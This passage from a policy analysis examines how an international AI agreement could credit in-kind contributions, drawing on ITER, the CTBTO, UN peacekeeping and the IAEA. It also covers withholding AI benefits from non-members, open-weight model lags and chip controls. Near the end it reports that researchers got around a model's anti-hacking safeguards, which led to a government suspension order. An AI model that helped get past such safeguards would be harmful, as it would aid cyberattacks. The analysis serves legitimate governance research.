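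A contributor can spend far more than it is credited for. The United States had contributed about $975 million in kind by 2017, according to Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* (2018). Seven years later, its credits came to only about €230 million at ITER's exchange rate. Some of the money presumably went into parts that had not yet reached a milestone, so the two figures do not measure quite the same work.

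With fixed values, ITER doesn't have to compare seven sets of national accounts, which would be very hard. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put the cost of building the reactor at $65 billion, while ITER's own figure was $22 billion. The department had scaled up from American costs and added a reserve of nearly 50 percent for overruns, whereas South Korea, China and Japan added none. ITER's director general noted that manufacturing in China, India, Russia and South Korea cost 15 to 20 percent less than in Europe.

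A delivered part may not work. Repairs to sections of the vacuum vessel and to the thermal shield interrupted part of ITER's assembly for nearly two years. An AI inspectorate that accepted donated cameras or chip-tracking software would need to test them and check them for backdoors before giving credit.

### The test-ban organization: lower dues after certification

The organization preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. Its members owe dues on a scale adapted from the UN's. Under the CTBTO's *Financial Regulations and Rules of the Preparatory Commission* (2022), a state that builds or upgrades a station with its own money can ask for a reduction in its dues.

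The state must apply before the members adopt the budget, with a description of the work, an estimate of its cost and the expected dates. The station must already be in the organization's program, so a state cannot charge the organization for a station it did not ask for. The staff check whether the price is reasonable, and the members then vote on the request. During construction, the state reports its costs every six months. If the final cost exceeds the approved amount, the state pays the excess unless the members agree otherwise.

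The reduction starts only after the organization certifies the station, and it cannot exceed half of the state's dues for that year. The members may let the state carry any remainder into later years. Suppose a state owes 10 a year and builds a station at an agreed cost of 12. It pays full dues during construction. After certification, it pays 5 in the first year, 5 in the second and 8 in the third, for a total reduction of 12.

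The cap protects the organization's cash income. If every member could pay entirely in stations, the CTBTO would own a network but have no money for the staff who read the data. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem with donated equipment.

### Peacekeeping and nuclear safeguards

UN peacekeeping repays contributors in cash. From July 2022 the UN paid governments $1,448 a month for each soldier or police officer in their units, whatever country they came from. A battalion of 800 brought in about $13.9 million a year. The rate is based on a survey of what governments spend on allowances, personal kit, medical checks, transport at home and training for the mission, but not on ordinary salaries, which they would owe anyway.

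The latest survey covered ten countries, which supplied 56 percent of the personnel in such units from 2022 to 2024. Their average cost was $1,474.68, or 1.8 percent above the rate, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 29th plenary meeting* (2026). On June 30, 2026, the General Assembly's budget committee adopted an updated rate. The Assembly can choose any figure, whatever the survey finds. In an earlier round, developing countries asked for $1,763 and the committee agreed on $1,332, VOA reported.

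The UN reimburses equipment at separate rates. In January 2026 member states agreed to raise them by 1.58 percent, which adds $10.76 million to the yearly cost, according to UN Transcripts. The whole bill must therefore be around $680 million. At the end of April 2026 the UN had paid for its troops in full but still owed governments $483 million for equipment on active missions, because other members had not paid their dues. A state that gets a credit against its own dues does not have to wait for other members to pay.

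The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) pays for inspections from its regular budget, but it depends more and more on voluntary money and in-kind support to improve its methods and equipment, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. Twenty-four support programs supply help such as experts, training sites and places to test equipment, on top of assessed dues. Donors get contact with the agency's specialists and experience for their own staff, which may be reason enough for a country with a nuclear industry to contribute. Relying on voluntary support would be a risky way to fund an AI inspectorate, whose methods would need constant improvement because the technology it inspects changes so quickly.

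| Organization | What members supply | How it values the contribution | What the member receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Reactor parts and staff | Value fixed in advance | Credit toward its share |
| CTBTO | Monitoring stations | Agreed cost, up to the approved amount | Lower dues after certification |
| UN peacekeeping | Troops and police | One monthly rate for all countries | Cash |
| IAEA support programs | Experts, facilities and money | No credit against dues | Experience and contacts |

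### Cost, price and usefulness

An AI agreement could value a contribution at what it cost the giver, at what the inspectorate would have paid to buy it, or at what it adds to enforcement. These amounts can be very different.

Suppose a state owes 10 a year and spends 6 running a monitoring site. A contractor would have run the same site for 4, and the inspectorate's experts judge that the site does as much for enforcement as 9 spent elsewhere. If the inspectorate credits the state with the contractor's price of 4, the state must pay the other 6 in cash. Its total spending is then 12, including the 6 for the site.

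The site also saves the inspectorate the 4 it would have paid the contractor. If the credit is larger than that, other members have to make up the difference.

| Basis for the credit | Credit | Cash the state pays | Total the state bears | Extra cost to other members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 0 | 10 | 16 | None; the budget gains 4 |
| Cost to the giver | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Price of buying it | 4 | 6 | 12 | None |
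| Value to enforcement | 9 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

Crediting the giver's cost gives the state no reason to economize, though it seems fair because the state bears exactly the 10 it owes. If the state spent 8 on the site instead of 6, its cash payment would fall to 2 and it would still bear 10. Many governments would prefer the expensive site because the extra money would go to their own builders and engineers instead of the inspectorate. The CTBTO limits this by agreeing on the cost beforehand and checking it against market prices.

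If the work is credited at the contractor's price of 4, the state would do better to pay 10 in cash and let the contractor run the site. That is the right result if the contractor can run it. A state that could run the site for 3 would volunteer, because it would bear only 9, the 3 it spends plus the 6 it still owes in cash. But if the state will not let a foreign contractor onto its territory, the work is not available at 4, and an inspectorate that insists on that price may get no site.

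Giving credit for usefulness would attract the contributions that matter most, including some that are easy to provide. A small country on a smuggling route could earn a large credit for its customs records. But the value of one contribution depends on the others. If inspectors need records from two ports to trace a shipment, each port can truthfully claim that the whole result depends on it. If the result is worth 9, the ports could claim 18 between them. The inspectorate could give each 4.5, but it would have to change this division if a third port offered the same records. Members would also keep arguing over the experts' scores, and the states with the most diplomats would probably do best.

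The purchase price is the safest basis for valuing ordinary goods and services, because it leaves other members' bills unchanged. It works only if the inspectorate had already planned to buy the item, which is why the CTBTO's rule about its program matters. For a site that only one state can provide, members could negotiate a fixed value in advance, as ITER does. Usefulness is better suited to deciding what the inspectorate should acquire than to calculating what each member owes.

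Any single scale would also let a rich state pay cash instead of guarding its ports. The CTBTO's cap on in-kind contributions ensures that members pay at least some of their dues in cash. An AI agreement would also need a short list of duties that members cannot replace with cash, which would have to include checking exports and admitting inspectors.

### Secret intelligence

Some intelligence has a market price. Companies sell satellite images, and an analyst on loan has a salary. An informant inside a hidden project has no market price or salary, and no government would disclose its intelligence agency's accounts to prove what the informant cost.

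The inspectorate could give credit only for tips that an inspection confirms. Suppose a state spends 5 a year on its sources and has a one in five chance of a confirmed find. The credit for a find would have to be 25 to cover the expense on average. A credit that large might lead an agency to hold back a tip until a year when its government needed the credit, or to exaggerate its evidence against a rival. The rule would also give no credit for a careful search that found no violation, even though the other members would want to know that the search had been done.

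Secret intelligence should probably not count toward a state's contribution. States with capable agencies would watch for dangerous projects in their own interest, as Scher and colleagues expect, and credit that they could not justify in public would make every other member suspicious of the accounts. The drawback is that the United States, which would probably supply much of the intelligence, would get no credit for it and might demand lower dues instead.

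### Lost chip sales

An export ban can cost a state far more than its dues. Suppose a company refuses an order for $1 billion of chips that would have cost $600 million to make. If its factory stands idle, the company loses $400 million. If another customer buys the same chips for $950 million, the company loses $50 million. If demand is strong enough that the other customer pays full price, the company loses nothing. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban, and the exporter has a strong incentive to claim the largest loss.

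A credit of $400 million would also use up four-fifths of the budget of a $500 million inspectorate. Capping the credit at half a year's dues would prevent that but leave it too small to change any exporter's mind. Dues are therefore the wrong way to compensate exporters. Members could instead treat the refusal to sell as a duty in its own right and negotiate any compensation separately, as a fixed sum agreed before the ban begins. The sum would sometimes be too large, but it would not grow each time a company reported turning down another order.

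### Work a state would have done anyway

Many states already control exports and monitor their rivals for their own reasons. If the agreement credits all of this work, members' dues fall and enforcement does not improve. Governments would also relabel whatever they could as enforcement, much as Italian officials hoped to count a bridge toward NATO's defense spending target.

The organizations above have partial remedies. The UN's survey leaves out ordinary salaries. The CTBTO requires approval in advance, which rules out claims for stations a state finished long ago, but a state could still claim for a new station it would have built anyway.

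A strict test that credits only new offices would be unfair to states that acted early. Suppose two countries each owe 10 a year and run identical chip-tracing offices, which cost 2 a year each. One opened its office before the agreement and the other after it. Under the strict test, the first country bears 12 a year and the second bears 10. Any government that expected this would delay its office until the treaty was signed, perhaps by several years. Members could avoid the delay by crediting both offices' running costs equally. They would then pay 2 a year for work that was already under way, which may be a reasonable price for not punishing the country that started first.

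### States with little to give

Credits against dues are almost useless to the poorest members because their dues are so low. A state on the UN's minimum rate would owe $5,000 a year to an inspectorate with an annual budget of $500 million. If it lent an inspector for a year at a cost of $100,000 and could deduct at most half its dues each year, it would need 40 years to recover the money.

Cash repayment would serve such a state much better. Even at the UN's troop rate of $1,448 a month, one inspector would bring in $17,376 a year, more than three times the state's dues. Eight of the ten countries in the UN's latest survey have low or lower-middle incomes, so a flat rate can draw large contributions from poorer states. A flat rate also gives the best return to governments with the lowest costs. This is harmless for guards and drivers but could be a problem for engineers who know how to examine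 an AI chip. An inspectorate would need different rates for different skills, and enough cash in reserve to repay poor governments before rich ones pay their dues.

The CTBTO's rules also let one state pay for work on a station in another state's territory, if the host agrees. The states tell the organization how they will divide the work and the reduction in dues. Under a similar rule, Japan could equip a customs laboratory in a country with a busy port and few specialists, and be credited with most of the contribution. The host would supply the building and some of the staff, and would have to let the laboratory examine the cargo.

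## Which AI benefits can be withheld from non-members

Once members have agreed on what each state owes, they need a benefit they can withhold from a state that does not meet its obligations. Many of AI's benefits are unsuitable because they reach everyone or because another supplier offers nearly the same thing.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the benefits that a leading AI country could share into three kinds. The country could share resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and training for engineers. It could share access to finished systems, through apps, APIs or downloadable models. Or it could share money, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax they pay. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI widely and quickly anyway. In that case, a club would struggle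 to use AI as a reward for joining, because non-members could get it through the market.

A country that receives none of these will still gain from new medicines, published science and cheaper goods.

| Benefit | Who can withhold it | How fast | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access to frontier models | The developer or its government | Within hours | Downloadable models; accounts in someone else's name |
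| AI chips | Governments and firms along the supply chain | New sales stop at once; installed chips run for years | Smuggling; rented computing; Chinese chips |
| Cloud computing | The data center's operator or the state that licenses its chips | Within hours | Rival clouds; front companies |
| Help in adapting models | The company or agency that gives it | When a project ends | Trained people keep their skills |
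| AI dividend | Whoever pays it | At the next payment | Hardly at all, unless a rival also pays |
| Medicines, science, cheaper goods | Patent holders and exporters, in part | Slowly | Mostly |
| A safer world | Nobody | Never | Completely |

### What a state loses by staying out

Suppose frontier AI is worth 100 a year to a government, net of what it pays, and the best AI it could get outside the club is worth 88. Exclusion would make this government lose only the difference, 12 a year. In the ten-state model, a state joins if it would lose at least 8 by staying out, so this government would join.

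| Value inside the club | Value of the best alternative | Gap | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 12 | 4 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | −3 |
| 300 | 295 | 5 | −3 |
| 300 | 264 | 36 | 28 |

If the alternative improves to 95, the government stays out. AI could then become three times as valuable and the government would still stay out, as long as the gap stayed at 5 or less. Growth in AI's value helps the club only if that gap widens. In the last row, the alternative is 12 percent worse, as in the first, but 12 percent of a larger value is a much stronger reason to join.

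The gap between members and non-members depends on what members get, which may be less than frontier access. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while giving other partners "subfrontier levels of compute". There are good safety reasons for such tiers. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities as one of three pillars, alongside redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing certain technologies could bring a lagging state close enough to the lead to tempt it into racing.

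But a lower tier also gives the club less leverage over the members in it. If ordinary members get models six months behind the best ones, and anyone can download models just as good, those members lose no access by leaving. Only top-tier members would have much to lose, even though most of the countries whose ports and customs records the club needs are in the lower tier.

### Access to models and help in using them

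A developer can close an account at any time, and its government can order it to, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Companies already exclude whole countries. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, and Anthropic excluded the same seven countries plus Libya and Myanmar. Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, was available almost everywhere.

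Exclusion did not stop Chinese developers from learning from American models. Through distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one, so a few ordinary-looking accounts can give an excluded country some of the benefit. American companies have recently become better at preventing this. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Reuters that the Chinese company Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards.

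Distillation helps a rival developer far more than it helps an excluded health ministry. The ministry needs thousands of people to use a model openly every day, which it could hardly do through false accounts. Most governments would benefit from distillation mainly through the model that the rival developer then releases.

Help in adapting models includes fitting a model to local languages and teaching civil servants to use it. In a country with few computers and unreliable internet, API access may be worth little without this help, so the help can raise the value of everything else the club offers. The threat of withholding this help is strongest early on, because a provider can refuse to start new projects but cannot take back what people have already learned. Other providers can also step in, since training engineers requires neither a frontier model nor advanced chips.

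### Chips and cloud computing

Chips are harder to replace because nearly all of them depend on a handful of suppliers, such as TSMC and ASML, and American companies led by Nvidia design most of them. CNAS calls computing power one of Washington's best levers because it requires physical hardware with a narrow supply chain, while know-how spreads easily. The United States began to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines in 2019 and to AI chips in 2022.

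A chip embargo works more slowly than closing an account. The excluded country keeps the chips it has, so the embargo starts to hurt as the country's needs grow and newer chips appear elsewhere. In the meantime, it can look for smugglers. CNAS reports that smuggling has given China access to advanced chips.

A non-member can also rent chips abroad. Until recently, Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers. Those chips were decisive in developing Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which cites The Information. In November, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments this way. Anyone who supplies American chips to a foreign data center now needs a license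 if the center gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s provide.

That threshold restricts training much more than use. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up half a byte, one copy takes up 1.4 trillion bytes. An H100 holds 80 billion bytes, so a copy needs at least 18 of them, which would cost about $560,000 at the price Scher and colleagues give. The computing power of 750 H100s is far too little to train a frontier model, but it could run about 40 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which might serve several government departments.

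Even if a model is free, a country that wanted it in every school and clinic would need many copies and a steady supply of chips, because one copy can answer only so many people at once. A club that controlled the chips could therefore limit how much outsiders gained from models it had failed to keep from them. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, a state outside the agreement could not run one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own H100s. The draft allows only sixteen H100s outside monitored sites, and the weights would not fit on them, though newer chips hold more.

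China's own chips are the main threat to this kind of control. China has committed close to $100 billion through its state semiconductor fund, according to CNAS, which warns that the investment could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control. It had not done so by late 2026. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing, The Business Times reports. If Chinese chips were plentiful and equally good, losing access to Nvidia's would not cause such a delay.

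### AI dividends

The club can easily withhold money from non-members, so all of a dividend counts as leverage. If frontier AI from the club is worth 100 a year to a state and a rival offers AI worth 88, the state would lose 12 a year by leaving. A dividend of 12 a year gives it an equally strong reason to stay.

O'Keefe and other researchers proposed the best-known version, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. A company would make a binding promise to give away part of any profits above an enormous threshold, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output. It would sign before anyone knew whether it would become that profitable, when signing costs little because the company will probably never have to pay.

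One percent of world output is roughly $1.2 trillion a year. Suppose a company had promised a fifth of its earnings above that threshold and earned $1.6 trillion. It would owe $80 billion, or a little under $10 for each person on Earth. A country of 10 million people would get about $100 million a year. If the company paid only countries that enforced the limit, and those countries contained half the world's people, each country's payment would double. This might persuade a government to pay for inspectors and a better customs service, but probably not to give up a billion dollars of trade with a neighbor.

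No company has ever earned a profit large enough to trigger a windfall clause, so a club cannot yet punish anyone by withholding the payouts. The clause is also meant to benefit humanity in general, so restricting payouts to states that enforce the limit would change its purpose and cut off people who had no say in their government's decision.

Other kinds of payment could start sooner. Dennis and colleagues list cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global development fund. Taxes could pay for transfers now, but a legislature would have to approve them, and voters may not like sending money abroad while AI threatens their own jobs. Shares would gain value as soon as investors expected large profits. A state that owned them outright could sell them and then stop enforcing, so the club would have to hold them in trust and pass on only the income.

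### Gains that reach everyone

If AI helps a company discover a medicine, the company can refuse to sell it in a particular country. But the patent describes the drug and eventually expires, and governments can authorize other manufacturers to make copies. Few members would want to deny patients a treatment because the patients' government had neglected its export controls. A published scientific result is even harder to withhold, since anyone can read it. Cheaper goods spread through trade, which members could stop only with an embargo that would also hurt their own exporters.

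Members will want outsiders to have some benefits, such as AI for cyber defense. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States already gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit. Withholding a warning as punishment would endanger American satellites too.

A club's leverage is therefore smaller than AI's total value to a non-member. For example, if AI is worth 200 units to a country, but 100 of those come through medicines and cheaper imports whatever the country does, and a downloadable model supplies another 88, the club can withhold only 12.

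### How far downloadable models trail

The best alternative to API access is usually an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Several groups have measured how many months these models lag behind the best closed ones.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. A complete attack on one of the networks takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

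American tests of a broader range of abilities show a similar delay. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It later found GLM-5.2, released in June, about equal overall to a closed model from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the lag on several tests. The most recent comparison, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), reports how many days open models took to match particular closed ones.

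| Test | Open model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's range of benchmarks, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI's range of benchmarks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch's general index, January to May 2026 | Best available | 4 months on average |
| AISI's short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's 32-step network attack, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
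| Epoch's furniture test, September 2026 | Best available | 7 months |
| Epoch's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Progress Index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Progress Index, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

Most of these figures fall between three and eight months. The lag on everyday work may be longer, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones.

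A single model can also lead on one task and trail on another. When Kimi K3 came out, it beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but The Decoder reported that it was far behind American models at exploiting security flaws. A government that mainly wants AI to process tax forms may therefore lose almost nothing by staying out of the club, while one that fears cyberattacks could lose a lot.

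*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its general index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of three leading American models with 53. By December 4, according to EconoTimes, Kimi had 46 or 47 points and was 11 or 12 behind the leaders. The same model cannot have lost that much ability in six weeks, so the scale must have changed, and the difference between the two gaps means little. But the December figure suggests that it was premature in October to conclude that the gap had closed.

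Whether a state would join depends on how much value it places on the months of progress it would otherwise lose. If each month is worth 2 to a government, a six-month lag gives a gap of 12, a four-month lag gives 8, which is just enough, and a three-month lag gives 6, which is too little. Current measurements of the lag therefore fall on both sides of the threshold in this example. If progress sped up until each month was worth 4, even a three-month lag would be enough.

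Price narrows the gap further. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. A government with a small budget may prefer a cheaper model that is a few months older, and may also prefer one that nobody can switch off.

Once open models reach a certain level, their lag behind the best models may stop mattering for most work. DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and office tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. A state that would have found a free model useless in 2025 could now run part of its administration on one.

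### Rival suppliers

Chinese companies supply most of the leading open models, but American companies release them too. Amazon's Ergo, for example, matched the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after about six months. A club that wanted to keep its lead over non-members would have to stop its own members' companies from releasing open models close to the frontier. It could do nothing about those already released because, as AISI points out, developers cannot withdraw a model once they release its weights.

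Whether China belongs to the club matters more than any technical safeguard. If it stays out, any government the club threatens to cut off can turn to Chinese models. If it joins, as planned in the draft superintelligence treaty, the largest rival supplier disappears, and leakage would come mainly from models already downloaded and from developers elsewhere. But China would probably want something in return for giving up a business that also wins it influence.

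China has meanwhile built its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, and its headquarters are in Shanghai, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). China proposed it as an answer to the demands of poorer countries. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and that it is outside the United Nations, although Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing.

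*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes an agreement that aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for everyone. It describes no duty to act against countries that develop dangerous AI. If the organization offers help without such a duty, most governments will find it an easier bargain than a club that requires them to enforce AI restraint.

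So far, the concrete offer is small. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, an average of fewer than ten a year for each of more than a hundred countries. WAICO could matter more as a channel for models, data centers and Chinese chips, if China ever has enough to export.

American controls may make that channel more attractive. The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the US government fears that companies there will pass them on, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with American parent companies are largely exempt. Brazil and Indonesia are founding members of WAICO, and both are large countries that an American-led club would want as members. The rule may reduce leakage to China, but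 it also gives these two countries another reason to look for a different supplier.

### Can control of chips keep the gap open?

Some people expect computing power to decide the AI race. A country with more chips can train larger models, run more copies of them and try more experiments. CNAS argued in July 2025 that these advantages reinforce one another, and that the gap between the United States and China should widen as export controls took effect.

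Measurements since then have not clearly confirmed this prediction. AISI found that the lag in hacking skills shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to an average of four in early 2026. But Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad throughout that period, so these measurements are not a fair test of the prediction.

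The test began in November 2026, when the rule on remote access took effect. Chinese developers suddenly face "a dire future", according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, because they are losing access to rented chips and American models' answers at the same time. The new limits could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later, and KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

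Longer intervals between releases would increase the club's leverage. Suppose each new Kimi model appears four months behind the frontier. If releases are six months apart, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next release, and averages seven. If they are a year apart, it grows to sixteen months and averages ten. At 2 per month, the average gap would rise from 14 to 20. Other open developers could fill part of the interval, so the real increase would be smaller.

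Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some support to those who expect diffusion to win, because it appeared after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. The commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, treats it as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on copying, and Moonshot credits its own inventions for the earlier K3. But Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, explains that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. It is therefore little evidence of whether Moonshot could build a new model from scratch without foreign chips.

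Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that the company says performs like models three or four times its size. CNAS cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. Restrictions can also speed up the search for substitutes. CNAS notes that even close American allies have called for computing that does not depend on the United States.

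The evidence suggests that chip controls can slow outsiders, but there is little evidence that they can stop them. Slowing them may be enough for a club, which only needs to keep outsiders far enough behind that membership is worth its burdens. However, the reports of delays at Z.ai and Moonshot rest on unnamed sources and predictions. If both companies release competitive models by mid-2027 anyway, the case for using chips to exclude non-members will look much weaker.

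### When the frontier stops moving

A successful halt would create a different problem, because members would stop making their models more capable while outsiders could keep improving theirs until they reached the same limit.

If members' models are six months ahead of outside alternatives when the halt begins, that lead is initially worth 12 to the government that values a month of progress at 2. If the alternatives keep improving at their old speed, the lead is worth 8 after two months, and after that the government would do better to leave. After six months, members have no better models than anyone else.

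Denying chips to outsiders would slow their efforts to match the frozen models. An outsider with an eighth of the computing power used to train those models would have to wait for training methods to become eight times as efficient. If the computing power required halves every eight months, that would take two years. An agreement that also restricted research into more efficient training could lengthen the wait.

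Members could try to maintain the capability gap by preventing outsiders from training equally capable models, even below the limit. But they would need other states' inspectors, customs officers and intelligence agencies to do it, and the gap is those states' incentive to help. If enforcement weakened, the reward for enforcing would shrink. Outsiders would also have good reason to object to a safety agreement that held them below a level members considered safe for themselves.

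To last, a club would therefore have to offer more than better models. Chips would keep their value during a halt, because a country with more of them could run more copies of the same model, and so treat more patients and answer more citizens' questions. A dividend would keep its value as long as AI companies made money. Both would have to be in place while members still gained from access to the models, since after that they would have little reason to wait for a promised payment.

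## Revocable access and transferred weights as leverage

A provider can only threaten to withdraw what it still controls. It controls nearly everything when a partner uses a model over the internet, but little more than future versions once the partner has a copy of the weights.

### What the provider keeps in each case

With API access, the provider keeps the weights on servers it runs or rents, so it can close an account, raise the price, add a safeguard or replace the model without touching anything in the partner's country. It can't recover the answers it has already sent, including any software the model wrote.

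A provider can also send an encrypted copy of a model to run in the partner's own data center. Once the chips prove that they are running approved software, they receive a key and use it in a protected mode designed to let the operators use the model without reading its weights. Nvidia has offered such a mode since the H100. If each key lasts a month, the provider can stop the model by not sending the next one. But the partner has the machines and the encrypted copy, and its engineers could spend years trying to break the protection.

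A provider that has exported chips can refuse new sales, repairs and software updates, but the installed chips will still run any model their owner can get.

After handing over the weights, the provider can withhold only later versions and technical help. It can't delete the copy, see how the recipient uses it or repair its safeguards. The recipient can retrain the model to remove those safeguards, or pass the weights to another country. The recipient still needs chips to run the model, so a state that rents its computing abroad remains dependent on its supplier.

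| Form of access | What the provider can switch off | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| API access | The whole service | Past answers and the software built from them |
| Locked weights in the partner's data center | The model, once its key expires | The machines and the encrypted copy |
| Exported chips | New sales, repairs, updates | Chips already installed |
| Transferred weights | Later versions and help | The model itself |

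### How much the threat is worth

In the ten-state model, a state that stops enforcing saves 8 a year and loses access worth 12, so the threat to end API access works. If the state instead holds weights that keep 70 percent of that value without updates, it would keep 8.4 after a cut-off and lose only 3.6. That is less than the 8 it saves, so it would stop enforcing. Holding the weights has the same effect as 70 percent leakage, and the threat stops working when leakage reaches one third.

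Weights and chips lose value over time, so the threat to cut off access grows stronger. Suppose the weights lose 30 percent of their remaining value each year, and a state that received its whole benefit as chips would lose a fifth of them each year.

| What the state holds when it quits | Loss in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Locked weights, if the lock holds | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
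| Chips | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Transferred weights | 3.6 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.1 |

A state with transferred weights gains by staying out for three years, saving 24 and losing 17.6. In the fourth year it would rather be a member again. If the club readmitted it then, it would get a fresh copy of the weights and could quit again. To make quitting unprofitable, the club would have to keep it out for seven years, which is a long time in AI.

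A state that broke the lock on the weights would keep 8.4, so the threat works as long as the state puts its chance of breaking the lock below about 48 percent.

### The American order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing security flaws. Organizations in more than 15 countries had already used Mythos in this way, including power and water suppliers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

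At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Gordon's *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026), said no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality.

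The letter did not explain the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It had argued from the start that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling the model, and that applying that standard would halt nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that argument, though it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

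Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, the company shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available, so most customers lost the newest model but kept the next best one.

The government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on June 26. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests. On June 30, the Commerce Department withdrew the license requirement, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos took longer to reach foreign users. Euronews reported on September 10 that the EU had gained access (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

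Anthropic offered the US government early access to important new models, dedicated staff and computing power for tests in return for a closer relationship. Foreign customers got their service back under arrangements they had no part in making.

In an 18-day outage, a state loses only about 0.6 of the 12 that a year's access is worth. The greater damage was to confidence. Conditional access depends on partners believing that they will keep the benefit if they do their share, but no foreign government had broken a promise, so none could have kept its access by behaving better.

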